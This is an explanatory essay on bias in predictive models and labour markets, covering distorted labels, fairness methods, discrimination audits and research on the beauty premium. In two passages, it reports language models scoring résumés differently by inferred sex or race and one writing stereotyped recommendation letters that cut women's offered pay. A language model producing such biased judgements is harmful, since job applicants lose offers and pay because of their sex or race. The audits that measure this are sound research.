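Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out an input if it is related to the label and to the true outcome in opposite directions when the other inputs are held equal. They give the example of a model that predicts crime from arrest records. Of two people with the same number of arrests, the one from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests assigns them a higher risk.

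This rule requires the modeller to know which world they are in. In world 2, race moves the label and the quality in the same direction, and deleting race makes predictions worse. A modeller can calculate how an input relates to the label, but usually has to assume how it relates to the true outcome.

### Training with race, then averaging it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep an input in a model without letting it act as a proxy for a protected trait. They tested it on data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) describes the two steps. The modeller first trains the model on every input, including the protected trait, and then makes predictions using the trait's population average for everyone.

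Suppose each year of experience really adds 0.02 stars and customers dock group B 0.1 stars. Workers in group A average 10 years of experience and those in group B average 5, so the average ratings are again 4.6 and 4.4. If the platform deletes race from the data, the coefficient on experience picks up some of the effect of race. When experience has a standard deviation of 2.5 years within each group, the model predicts 0.03 more stars for each year of experience, and the gap between the groups' average predictions is 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 stars.

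If race is an input during training, the model correctly estimates a gain of 0.02 stars per year of experience and a penalty of 0.1 stars for group B. Half the workers are from group B, so when making predictions the platform enters one half for everyone, which takes 0.05 stars off every prediction. The average predictions for the two groups are 4.55 and 4.45. This gap of 0.1 comes entirely from experience, so an A worker and a B worker with the same experience get the same prediction.

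*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* also offers a variant in which the modeller trains only on white people's records and applies the result to everyone. This is useful if prejudice changes how much the other inputs count. If customers ignore a group B plumber's certificates, a model trained on everyone will undervalue certificates, whereas a model trained only on group A will not. In the article's invented data on defendants who miss court dates, a criminal record adds 54.1 percentage points of risk under Pope and Sydnor's method and 66.6 under the variant. The article reported no known use of either method as of 2020. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows modellers to use race in training at all.

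In the two-world example, the groups do not differ in experience, so race accounts for the whole gap and Pope and Sydnor's method removes all of it. The table shows the average prediction for each group, assuming postcode is the only other input.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with race as an input | 4.60 | 4.40 |
| Prediction with race deleted and postcode kept | 4.54 | 4.46 |
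| Prediction after training with race, then averaging it | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| True quality in world 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| True quality in world 2 | 4.60 | 4.40 |

In world 1 the method does what the platform needs, because the two groups rank equally, as they should, even though every prediction is 0.1 too low. In world 2 it hides a real difference, and customers who hire B plumbers get worse repairs than the model predicts. The method removes any difference associated with race that the other inputs don't explain, and it cannot distinguish prejudice from quality.

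Averaging race also leaves in place any prejudice already in the other inputs. In world 1, the B plumbers' past average ratings are 0.2 lower. If the platform adds these ratings as an input, with a reliability of 0.5, half of that difference carries over into the predictions, leaving a gap of 0.1 between two groups whose work is equally good.

### Health spending in place of illness

A well-known case of a misleading label comes from American health care, where unequal treatment of patients caused the distortion. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between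 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. The algorithm was meant to find the sickest patients, but its label was the cost of their care.

Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients with the same score had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Checking the algorithm against its own label, cost, would therefore not have revealed the problem. The researchers found the bias because they had medical records, which served the same purpose as repeat faults on the home-repair platform.

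Comparing average costs would have been misleading too. Black patients in the study cost $8,442 a year and white patients $7,540, so a hospital might have concluded that it was spending generously on Black patients. But they cost only 12% more while having 58% more active chronic illnesses. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives two main reasons for the shortfall. Black patients had less access to care, and discrimination made doctors less willing to suggest treatment and patients less willing to trust them. The systematic error in a label can therefore include much more than one person's dislike of another.

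The algorithm's maker confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with predicted illness. Chicago Booth reports that the new label cut the bias by 86% on one measure, and Public Health Post gives a reduction of 84%. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review the use of race in medical algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*.

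Later researchers got better results with limited data. Using a synthetic version of the hospital's data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept the flawed cost label but removed inputs. Their larger model had 150 inputs, and their smaller one had 128, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing possible labels, which could identify the least biased one from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. A firm therefore needs an outside measure for some cases, but perhaps not for all.

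### House prices

Zillow and many mortgage lenders use automated valuation models, which estimate a house's sale price from past sales. Those prices reflect buyers' tastes, as star ratings reflect customers' tastes. Suppose two identical houses have equally good schools and transport nearby. The one in a mostly white neighbourhood sells for $300,000, and the one in a mostly Black neighbourhood sells for $270,000 because many white buyers will not look there. A model trained on such sales will value the second house at $270,000 even if race is not an input, because it has the address. If the owner can borrow 80% of the estimate, that is $216,000 instead of $240,000.

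The lender can reasonably argue that the model predicts the market correctly. If the borrower stops paying, the lender will have to sell the house, and it will get $270,000. The lender wants to know the sale price itself, whereas a hospital looking for sick patients used cost only as a convenient substitute. An estimate of $300,000 could also lead a buyer to pay too much. But although the estimate is accurate, the owner still borrows $24,000 less because of other people's prejudice, much as B plumbers lose work on a platform that ranks by bookings.

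An outside measure is also much harder to find for a house than for a repair. The cost of rebuilding covers the building, but the land is worth whatever people will pay for it. That price can reflect a sea view, which is legitimate, and the race of the neighbours, which is not, but a sale record does not show how much comes from each. Researchers can compare houses in neighbourhoods with similar schools, crime and incomes, but past discrimination helped to shape those too.

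A valuation model can also get the market price wrong. If few houses sell in the mostly Black neighbourhood, the model may rely on sales from a poorer district nearby and estimate $250,000 for the house that would fetch $270,000. Comparing estimates with later sale prices would expose this $20,000 error, but not the $30,000 that buyers' prejudice took off the price.

In 2024, six US federal agencies issued a rule requiring mortgage lenders to have quality controls for these models from October 2025. The controls must include random testing and compliance with nondiscrimination law. Testing against sale prices should catch the $20,000 error, but the rule does not prescribe a test for discrimination, so lenders must decide for themselves how to handle the $30,000.

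## When the trait has a real effect, and whether that makes it legitimate

The lender who values a house at $270,000 is right about what it will sell for, even though buyers' prejudice lowered the price. A firm defending such a prediction will usually point out that it is accurate. That defence raises the questions of how a trait can really affect an outcome and which of those effects a firm may rely on.

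### Paths from a trait to an outcome

A causal channel is a path by which a trait, or something it brings about, changes the outcome itself. Researchers draw these paths with arrows:

- trait → outcome
- trait → skill or schooling → outcome
- trait → customers' reactions → outcome

A tall warehouse worker reaches the top shelf without a ladder, so height affects the work directly. If local firms refuse apprenticeships to group B, race affects the quality of B workers' repairs by limiting their training. If shoppers avoid a B salesperson, race affects sales through the shoppers' choices. A postcode that merely reveals a plumber's race has no such effect, because the plumber could move across the city and get the same ratings.

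Customers' prejudice is as much a cause of low sales as poor training is. Evidence that a cause is real doesn't settle whether a firm may base decisions on it, because that depends on what firms owe people.

A dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s is the standard example. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but that the gap vanished within departments. Women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) do not consider it unfair for sex to affect admission through the choice of department. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from mathematics could accept the same figures and disagree.

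### Four hard cases

The argument that using a trait is legitimate because it predicts profit needs three premises. The trait has to predict profit itself, not just something the firm happens to record. The firm has to be entitled to judge a person by a group average. And it must not matter why the trait affects profit.

Suppose a restaurant trains a hiring model on tips, and diners tip good-looking waiters 18% and the others 15%. If the waiters keep their tips, the restaurant gains nothing from the extra 3 points unless those diners also order more or come back more often. The model's predictions are accurate, but they are not predictions of profit. A manager who treats tips as a measure of service could turn away a faster waiter with a plainer face. (Whether looks also make people more productive is a separate question, which economists have studied at length.)

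Suppose young men cost a car insurer $1,200 a year in claims and young women $800. The difference is real and doesn't come from prejudice, but if the insurer charges by sex, a careful young man still pays for the claims of less careful ones. Sex affects claims largely through how far and how fast people drive, so an insurer that records mileage and speed can charge for those instead. Without those records, charging everyone $1,000 would make young women pay $200 more than their average claims. A firm that sells pensions has fewer alternatives to using sex, because women live longer on average and the firm can't measure in advance how long a particular customer will live.

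A film producer who casts a handsome actor as the romantic lead relies on customers' tastes, just as the lamp shop does. Most people accept this because the actor's looks are part of what the audience pays for. But a studio whose model found that films with white leads sold more tickets could make the same argument about race. The argument works for looks only because most people see nothing wrong with wanting to watch a beautiful face. Even for looks, it is weaker than it seems, since judgements of beauty can favour lighter skin.

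The salesperson whom racist customers avoid is the hardest case for anyone who denies that a real effect makes a prediction legitimate. The lost sales are real, and the shop may have that person's own sales record, so it does not need a group average. The only premise left to dispute is that the reason for the loss is irrelevant. A salesperson who insults customers may have the same sales figures but can stop insulting them, while the salesperson whom racist customers avoid can do nothing about their prejudice. A shop that acts on the prediction penalizes its employee for that prejudice.

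The owner can reply that a small shop should not have to pay for it either, especially if a rival across the street hires only A staff and takes the customers. That is a good argument for a rule that applies to both shops, because if every shop employs B salespeople, a customer who wants a lamp has to buy from one of them or go without.

### Removing some paths and keeping others

If only some paths are acceptable, a modeller can try to remove the effect of the others. Chiappa and Gillam call a decision fair to a person if it matches the decision that person would have received had their protected trait been different along the unfair paths only. The modeller draws the paths, decides which to permit, estimates how much each one contributes, and removes the contribution of those not permitted.

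In the version of the home-repair platform where each year of experience adds 0.02 stars and customers dock group B 0.1 stars, group A averages 10 years of experience and group B averages 5. Half of the 0.2-star gap therefore comes from experience and half from customers' reactions. One group B plumber has 7 years of experience.

| Paths the platform removes | Prediction for the B plumber |
|---|---|
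| None | 4.44 |
| Customers' reactions | 4.54 |
| Customers' reactions and the group difference in experience | 4.64 |

In the bottom row, this plumber has 2 years more experience than the group B average, so the platform credits them with 2 years more than the group A average, or 12 years. They get 4.64, the same as a group A plumber with 12 years. A group B plumber with 3 years would get 4.56, so the method still rewards individual differences in experience, which deleting experience from the model would not.

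Removing only customers' reactions ranks workers exactly as Pope and Sydnor's method does, because the two sets of predictions differ by the same 0.05 stars for every worker. The path-specific method becomes useful when an intermediate step, such as experience, partly results from unfair treatment.

Whether to remove the difference in experience depends on what the prediction is for. If firms refused apprenticeships to group B, this plumber is not to blame for the missing years, and a platform choosing whom to train might reasonably use 4.64. But a customer with a burst pipe gets a plumber with 7 years in the trade, whose work is worth 4.54. Some researchers favour removing every path, which is called counterfactual fairness. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that counterfactual fairness is the special case of path-specific fairness in which the modeller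 permits no path.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, used this approach to audit language models that score job applications. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so that names, schooling and experience varied with sex and race roughly as they do in the country. They treated the path through education and years of experience as permissible, since an employer might defend it as a business necessity, and the path through names and home states as impermissible. Then they estimated each path's effect in 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and trait.

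In 53 of the 120, both the permitted and forbidden paths affected scores. In 6, the trait's direct effect and its effect through the other inputs roughly cancelled out, so comparing average scores would have revealed no problem. In another 6, only qualifications mattered. Adding a profile photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The audit used small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones.

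Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations whose résumés did not state the applicant's sex or race, and concluded that the models had inferred these traits. But a model can respond only to what is on the résumé, and the direct effect is supposed to be what remains once names, states and qualifications are held fixed. The researchers grouped inputs with many possible values into broader categories, so some of the "direct" effect probably comes from differences between names that the grouping missed.

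The method also depends on judgments that cannot be made from data alone. Yu and colleagues say that deciding which paths are fair is a normative question and that other auditors could sort the inputs differently. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) points out that one analyst may treat education or neighbourhood as a legitimate step towards an outcome, while another treats it as a sign of accumulated disadvantage. The arrows in the causal graph can also be uncertain. When Zanna and colleagues ran three causal discovery procedures on the same income data, a path that one procedure found could be missing or unresolved in another.

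Missing information can also make the split between the paths wrong. Suppose plumbers whose parents were plumbers start younger and pick up better habits at home. If the platform does not record parents' jobs, the 0.02 stars per year will include some of the parents' effect. The 0.1 stars that customers dock is an assumption too, and the platform has to check it against a measure such as repeat faults before it removes anything.

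### Varying race and nothing else

These calculations estimate what would have happened to the same person if only their race had been different. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that this is the wrong way to detect discrimination. The objection goes beyond the usual practical one, that nobody can change a driver's race at the moment of a police stop. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an act and judges it, as "cruel" does. Measuring an effect cannot supply the judgement, which requires an account of what racial categories mean in a society and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings.

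Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to modularity, the technical assumption that each arrow in a diagram stands for a separate mechanism that one could alter without disturbing the others. In the Berkeley diagram, it means that one could change an applicant's sex without changing how applicants choose departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman in that society. Without those effects, sex would be a bodily feature like having size 8 feet, and nobody would need a law about it. The objection also applies to path-specific methods because, as Phenomenal World (2019) observes, they still switch race on and off at the top of the diagram.

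The common reply is that researchers can vary perceived race by sending employers identical applications under distinctively white and Black names. Kasy (2024) summarizes the idea in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, writing that one might argue that race does not cause anything, but racism does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view among researchers who study causes, and note that those who hold it commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

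However, changing the name changes more than one belief. An employer may also guess at the applicant's class or neighbourhood, and may judge the same gap in employment more harshly. Whether those guesses are part of perceiving race is the original dispute again. Still, if call-backs fall when only the name changes, the employer is treating applicants differently, and we can establish that without settling what race is. The experiment does not measure what happened before the application was written. It gives both applicants the same work history, although employers may not have given them the same chance to acquire one.

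### Discrimination at an earlier stage

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, offer a way to measure disparities that reach a decision from earlier ones. Direct discrimination means treating two people differently when the information about them is the same. Systemic discrimination reaches a decision through inputs that discrimination elsewhere has already shaped. Together they make up total discrimination, the gap between people who started out equally qualified:

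total = direct + systemic

In one of their examples, a nurse writes up a patient's history and a doctor then decides whether to recommend a cancer screening test. Suppose Black and white patients tell the nurse the same things, but the nurse's notes make white patients' histories sound more serious. The doctor recommends a test for white patients at medium or high risk, but for Black patients only at high risk.

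| Risk according to the notes | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% |
| High | 40% | 20% |

The doctor sends 80% of white patients and 20% of Black patients for the test, so total discrimination is 60 points. If the doctor applied the white patients' rule to everyone, 50% of Black patients would get the test. The remaining 30-point gap is systemic and comes from the notes, and the other 30 points are direct. But the split depends on which rule is applied to everyone. Under the Black patients' rule, 40% of white patients would get the test, which makes the systemic part 20 points and the direct part 40. Bohren and colleagues allow either calculation, or the average of the two.

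The total depends on where the researcher starts. A researcher who takes the nurse's notes as given measures only the disadvantage the doctor adds. Starting from patients' actual risk of cancer includes another disadvantage, because Black patients are less likely to know whether their parents had the disease if their families saw doctors less often. A researcher can reach a different conclusion about the same clinic from each of the three starting points.

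The researchers designed the iterated audit to measure the two parts in practice. It uses matched applications to test for direct discrimination at each stage, and also measures how the result of the earlier stage affects the later stage. Their 2024 draft of *Systemic Discrimination* reports two experiments.

In one, they sent made-up applications to car-industry firms in the United States, varying the applicant's name and whether the résumé listed a previous job. These are the call-back rates:

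| | White name | Black name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

An audit of only experienced applicants would find the 4-point gap but miss how hard it is to get that experience. To estimate how often call-backs lead to job offers, the researchers surveyed 107 hiring managers, who said that 55% of call-backs lead to an offer for inexperienced applicants and 71% for experienced ones. They also counted local job openings and found a median of eight per town.

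By a rough calculation from these figures, if each applicant tries eight firms, about 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants get a first job. When they all apply to eight firms again, some now with experience, about 82% of white applicants and 62% of Black applicants succeed. If Black applicants had got first jobs as often as white applicants, about 71% of them would have succeeded in the second round. So about 9 points of the 20-point gap are systemic, which fits the researchers' finding that measuring only direct discrimination misses nearly half of the total in a market of median size.

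The systemic part is smaller when the same figures are taken in the other order. If second-round employers treated everyone as they treat white applicants, Black applicants' success rate would rise to about 78%, leaving only 4 points due to the earlier round. Inexperience hurts Black applicants much more than white ones, so lacking a first job matters most while later employers still discriminate. The researchers also found that the systemic part is largest when the number of openings is moderate, since hardly anyone gets experience when there are very few and nearly everyone does when there are very many.

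In the other experiment, the researchers had a language model write letters of recommendation from identical résumés under male and female names. It described men as more independent ("independently spearheaded projects") and women as more dependable ("reliably developed and maintained software applications"). Then 296 hiring managers who had recruited for science and engineering jobs each rated four candidates. The candidates came in three versions. Version A had a man's name and a letter written for a man. Version B had a woman's name and the same letter with the name and pronouns changed. Version C had a woman's name and a letter written for a woman.

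Managers offered A 21% more pay than C and rated A 28.6% of a standard deviation more likely to be hired. They did not treat A and B significantly differently, and if anything offered B slightly more. Nearly the whole disadvantage came from the wording of the letters. A standard audit compares A with B, so it would have found no discrimination by these managers. The candidates were fictitious and a machine wrote the letters, so the experiment shows that such wording can keep women from getting jobs but doesn't measure how often this happens.

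Bohren and colleagues distinguish two ways that earlier discrimination can affect a decision. It can distort the information about people of equal ability, as the letters did, or it can change the ability itself, as refused apprenticeships do. A modeller who knows how a letter is distorted can correct for it. In the second case, a trait's effect on quality can be real and still result from discrimination. If group B's plumbers got less training because they were refused apprenticeships, their repairs may really be worse, and changing the prediction won't improve them.

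### Profit as the yardstick

Some people would say that none of this makes a model biased, as long as it accurately serves its owner's aim. In Kasy's version of the argument, an employer should hire everyone whose expected contribution to profit exceeds the wage. Rejecting a B applicant for a less profitable A applicant is bias, and it costs the employer money, but rejecting a B applicant who is less profitable is not bias. This notion of bias is close to Becker's taste-based discrimination, and Kasy finds that it underlies most definitions of fairness in computer science.

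The yardstick is useful for showing what is wrong with a manager who acts on a dislike at the firm's expense, or with a hospital algorithm that is meant to find the sickest patients but instead finds the most expensive ones.

Kasy objects that equating fairness with profit maximization protects the interests of the firm's owners. In one of his examples, an algorithm chooses whom to promote. It passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives, which might keep them from working outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximizes profit.

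Kasy also proves that as an employer gets closer to hiring exactly the profitable applicants, its decisions get closer to satisfying several common fairness tests, such as equal error rates across groups. An employer that makes no errors has an error rate of zero for every group. In the lamp shop, a model that predicted every salesperson's contribution perfectly would pass those tests and still reject B applicants wherever customers' prejudice made them unprofitable.

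Kasy would instead judge an algorithm by its effects on the welfare of the people it makes decisions about, giving more weight to those who are worse off. Suppose a firm can give a $10,000 raise to someone earning $40,000 or to someone earning $80,000. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption, the raise does nearly twice as much good for the lower-paid worker. The firm might still prefer to give it to the higher-paid worker, and Kasy allows for a compromise that gives profit some weight.

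His proposal would be hard for an employer to carry out, because employers know little about applicants' lives and have no obvious authority to decide whose welfare counts for more. It also leaves open whose welfare to count. Kasy's calculation covers only the people the decision is about, not the lamp shop's customers. A calculation that covered everyone would have to include the satisfaction racist customers get from being served by someone white, unless somebody first decided to exclude it.

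## Why better-looking people earn more

Good-looking people earn more on average than plain people, a difference economists call the beauty premium. One reason may be that employers, colleagues or customers enjoy looking at attractive people. Employers may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that attractive applicants do better work. Looks can also bring in money, as they do for film actors. Economists have spent more than thirty years trying to tell these explanations apart, at first with surveys and laboratory experiments and more recently with models that score photographs.

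### Premium and penalty

*Beauty and the Labor Market* (Hamermesh and Biddle, 1994) used American and Canadian surveys in which interviewers rated respondents' looks. Plain people earned 5 to 10% less than people of average looks, and good-looking people earned more than people of average looks by a slightly smaller margin. The effect was at least as large for men as for women.

Hamermesh and Biddle then compared occupations. If looks make people more productive, the pay premium for good looks should be large in jobs such as selling and small in jobs such as bookkeeping, and attractive people should tend to move into the jobs where it is large. If employers just like having attractive staff, the premium should appear in every occupation. They found some of this movement, but the premium depended little on occupation. They concluded that the evidence best supported taste-based discrimination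 by employers.

A premium in every occupation has another possible cause, which is that employers everywhere overrate attractive people.

### Solving mazes in Argentina

Mobius and Rosenblat (2006), in *Why Beauty Matters*, set up a small experimental labour market in which workers solved computer mazes, a task where looks don't help. In each of 33 sessions in Tucumán, five students acted as workers and five as employers. Each worker first solved a practice maze and predicted their own score, which the researchers used to measure confidence. The workers then had 15 minutes to solve as many mazes as they could. Employers estimated how many mazes each worker would solve, and those estimates determined most of the workers' pay. Employers lost 40 points for each maze by which an estimate was off.

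All five employers saw the same online résumé, which included the worker's practice time. One saw only the résumé. Another also saw a photograph, a third had a telephone call of up to five minutes, a fourth had both the photograph and the call, and the fifth had the photograph and a face-to-face interview.

Harvard Magazine's *Research on beauty's effect in the labor market by Mark Mobius* describes an experiment in which good-looking workers solved no more mazes than the others. Employers who saw only a résumé offered them no extra pay. Those who had a photograph, a phone call or both offered them 12 to 13% more, and those who met them offered 17% more.

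Mobius and Rosenblat attributed 40% of the beauty premium to a visual stereotype. Employers who saw a photograph wrongly expected attractive workers to do better, which is inaccurate statistical discrimination.

Another 20% came from confidence. Attractive workers predicted higher scores for themselves, and employers treated a confident manner as evidence of skill. Suppose an attractive worker expects to solve 12 mazes and a plain worker expects 10, and the employer gives half weight to the expectation each one conveys. The employer's estimate is then one maze higher for the attractive worker, though both solve 10. An employer who knew that good looks inflate confidence could correct for this, but Mobius and Rosenblat found no evidence that employers who could see the worker did so.

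The remaining 40% came from how attractive workers talked. They earned a premium even from employers who only heard them on the telephone, which Rosenblat told The Harvard Crimson was the most interesting finding. Better communication skills or a more pleasant voice might explain this premium. Neither helps a worker solve a maze, but a firm that sells insurance by telephone would have good reason to pay for both.

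The experiment also tested for taste, meaning a preference for paying better-looking workers more. Before giving their estimates, employers learned which ones would set a worker's pay, and about four in five estimates did. An employer with this taste would exaggerate only the estimates that counted, and would lose points for doing so. The three channels account for the whole premium, so taste explains none of it. However, Mobius and Rosenblat warn that a single short meeting is not a fair test, because taste is more likely to matter when people deal with each other repeatedly.

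A model trained on the wages from this experiment would learn to favour attractive workers, unlike one trained on the number of mazes solved. Removing the photographs would reduce this bias but not eliminate it if the wage model still had the workers' predictions of their own scores, because attractive workers are more confident and so predict higher scores.

People make the same kind of mistake about character. Emlyon business school describes an experiment in which people judged from photographs how far they could trust strangers with money. They thought beautiful people were much more trustworthy, but the beautiful people behaved no better or worse than anyone else.

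### Work with people and work with information

Hamermesh and Biddle's comparison of occupations depended on knowing which jobs reward looks. They tried a government dictionary of occupations, the opinions of eight adults, and a survey that asked employers whether appearance had mattered in their latest hire. All three describe the typical job in an occupation, even though jobs within it can differ. One accountant may spend the day with clients and another with spreadsheets.

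Misclassifying jobs makes the premium look more uniform than it is. Suppose looks add 10% to pay in jobs with a lot of personal contact and nothing in other jobs, and that a quarter of the jobs in each group belong in the other one. The researcher will measure premiums of 7.5% and 2.5%, and may conclude that employers reward looks in both kinds of job.

In *Beauty, Job Tasks, and Wages* (2018), Stinebrickner, Stinebrickner and Sullivan avoided this problem by asking people how they spent their working hours. They surveyed 506 graduates of Berea College in Kentucky, whose students come from relatively poor families, every year until 2014. Each graduate's attractiveness score was the average of 50 people's ratings of their student ID photograph on a five-point scale.

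The women who were one standard deviation better-looking earned 7.8% more. One standard deviation is about the distance from the middle of the group to the edge of its top sixth. When the researchers held college grades constant, the difference in pay was 7.1%, compared with 5.3% for grades that were one standard deviation higher. They then grouped the women's jobs by the task that took up the most time.

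| Main task of the job | Extra pay for looks | Extra pay for grades |
|---|---|---|
| People, high-skilled (supervising, negotiating) | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| People, low-skilled (serving, selling) | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Information, high-skilled | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Information, low-skilled | −3.9% | 2.3% |

Better-looking women earned more in jobs that involve working with people, and higher grades brought a larger pay premium in skilled jobs. Men showed the same pattern, with a premium for looks of 6.8% in people jobs and −2.4% in information jobs. The effect of looks in information jobs was not statistically distinguishable from zero for either sex. Women in the best-looking quarter were also 12 percentage points more likely to work with people than those in the plainest quarter.

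Stinebrickner and colleagues reject employer taste as the explanation because an employer who pays extra to have attractive staff should pay it to data analysts too. They estimate a premium of about 10% in jobs that involve working with people and zero in information jobs. The difference is clear in the data, but the zero is less certain, because the margin of error allows a premium of about 7%. They also cite an earlier study of lawyers, in which the premium was no smaller for the self-employed, who have no employer to favour them.

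This evidence does not rule out other people's taste for good looks as a cause of the premium. Diners may pay more to be near a good-looking waiter. That is productivity if the waiter's looks make the conversation easier and help diners choose a better meal, but customer discrimination if diners only enjoy looking at the waiter. Stinebrickner and colleagues accept that this distinction is hard to draw, but suggest that customers' taste cannot fully explain the premium, because it was as large for supervising and negotiating, which mostly involve colleagues, as for serving and selling. However, Becker's theory also covers discrimination that comes from colleagues' tastes.

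Mistaken beliefs could also produce a beauty premium only in work with people. In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2015) ran a laboratory labour market with three tasks. Attractive workers received higher wage bids for bargaining but not for data entry or analytical work. They traced the bargaining premium to biased beliefs about how well attractive people would perform. If employers outside the laboratory share those beliefs, they will overpay attractive negotiators but not attractive data clerks, which would fit the Berea figures.

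If employers favor attractive people because of a belief about their ability, looks should matter less as evidence about each person builds up. Hale, Regev and Rubinstein (2023), in *Do Looks Matter for an Academic Career in Economics?*, found that the looks of economists with new doctorates from leading American departments predicted both their research output and the jobs they got. Looks still predicted the rank of their departments even after their publications and citations were available. That counts against mistaken beliefs about research ability as the explanation. Departments may prefer attractive colleagues, or they may want good lecturers and believe that attractive people lecture well.

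Stinebrickner and colleagues say their approach provides no evidence about racial discrimination. The approach works for looks because researchers can plausibly name in advance the jobs in which looks might help with the work.

### Sixty-seven studies together

Bortnikova, Havranek and Irsova (2024), in *Beauty and Professional Success*, collected 1,159 estimates of the effect of facial beauty from 67 studies. They converted each estimate to the percentage change in earnings or productivity for a one-standard-deviation increase in beauty. The average was 4.3%, but individual studies reported effects from −5% to 30%.

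Some of the average beauty premium comes from which results researchers publish. A researcher who finds that plain people earn more will suspect a mistake and try another method, while one who finds an implausibly large premium is less likely to worry. Small, imprecise studies produce estimates that are far too high or far too low, so if the low ones go unpublished, the average of the rest is too high. Two patterns in the estimates suggest this is happening: those just above zero are far more common than those just below it, and less precise estimates tend to be larger.

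The standard correction uses the second pattern. Bortnikova and colleagues fitted a line through all the estimates:

estimate = 2.9 + 0.38 × standard error

A perfectly precise study would have a standard error of zero, and its estimate would be 2.9%. The average standard error of 3.75 adds about 1.4 points, bringing the figure back to 4.3%. Other corrections gave estimates from 3.5% down to almost zero, and Bortnikova and colleagues call 2.9% conservative.

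They then checked 33 features of the studies for ones that explained the remaining differences. The premium was about 5 percentage points higher for sex workers than for other people. Studies that held cognitive ability constant, for example with an IQ score, reported premiums about 2.3 percentage points lower. Few other features made a consistent difference, and the workers' sex, the country, and whether people or software had rated the faces did not. For everyone except sex workers, the premium after correcting for publication bias and holding cognitive ability constant was −0.1%, with an uncertainty range of −2.2% to 2.0%. Bortnikova and colleagues conclude that looks do not raise earnings by themselves, and that attractive people earn more because they tend to be more intelligent.

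The Berea results fit poorly with this conclusion, since adding grades and entrance test scores hardly changed the premium there. Graduates of one college may be so alike in ability that adjusting for it makes little difference. The link between beauty and intelligence is also in doubt. Bortnikova and colleagues suggest that it may be genetic but describe the direct evidence as inconclusive, and Mobius and Rosenblat cite research that found no correlation.

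Even if looks and ability are linked, the link can come from the way people treat attractive children. Mobius and Rosenblat describe a theory from social psychology in which teachers expect better-looking children to do well and give them more attention, which makes the expectation come true. If that attention raises an attractive child's test scores enough to add 2% to their adult pay, a regression that holds test scores constant will estimate a premium of zero, although this person earns 2% more because of their looks. The employer who pays for the higher skill is not discriminating, but the difference in pay is systemic discrimination that began at school. Controlling for ability therefore helps detect discrimination by employers but is much less useful for detecting discrimination in the market as a whole.

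The meta-analysis also cannot test the Berea finding well, because most of its 67 studies did not record what people did at work. Bortnikova and colleagues compared occupations where looks seem important, such as law, politics and sales, with other occupations and found no systematic difference. Stinebrickner and colleagues had criticized this kind of grouping by occupation.

### Does equal pay for equal output rule out taste?

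Bortnikova and colleagues also argue against employers' taste for beauty as the explanation. Employers with such a taste would pay attractive workers more than their output justifies, so looks should raise earnings by more than they raise productivity. About 40% of the 1,159 estimates concern productivity, and the average effect was 4.3% for both productivity and earnings.

The argument counts against employers' taste as the reason for higher pay, but not against customers' taste. Suppose shoppers buy 5% more lamps from a good-looking salesperson who explains the lamps no better than anyone else, and the shop pays by commission. The salesperson's looks then raise both sales and pay by 5%, entirely because of the shoppers' taste. Several of the other productivity measures also depend on how people respond to a face. Voters decide elections, television audiences choose which athletes to watch,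 and teachers who mark work may know the student.

The averages also depend on how the studies are weighted. Some studies contributed many estimates and others only a few, so Bortnikova and colleagues report a second set of averages that weights every study equally.

| Outcome | Average of all estimates | Average with equal weight per study |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Results in education | 3.2% | 3.8% |
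| Teaching and research | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Sport | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Elections | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Other, such as sales and analysts' forecasts | 3.0% | 2.2% |

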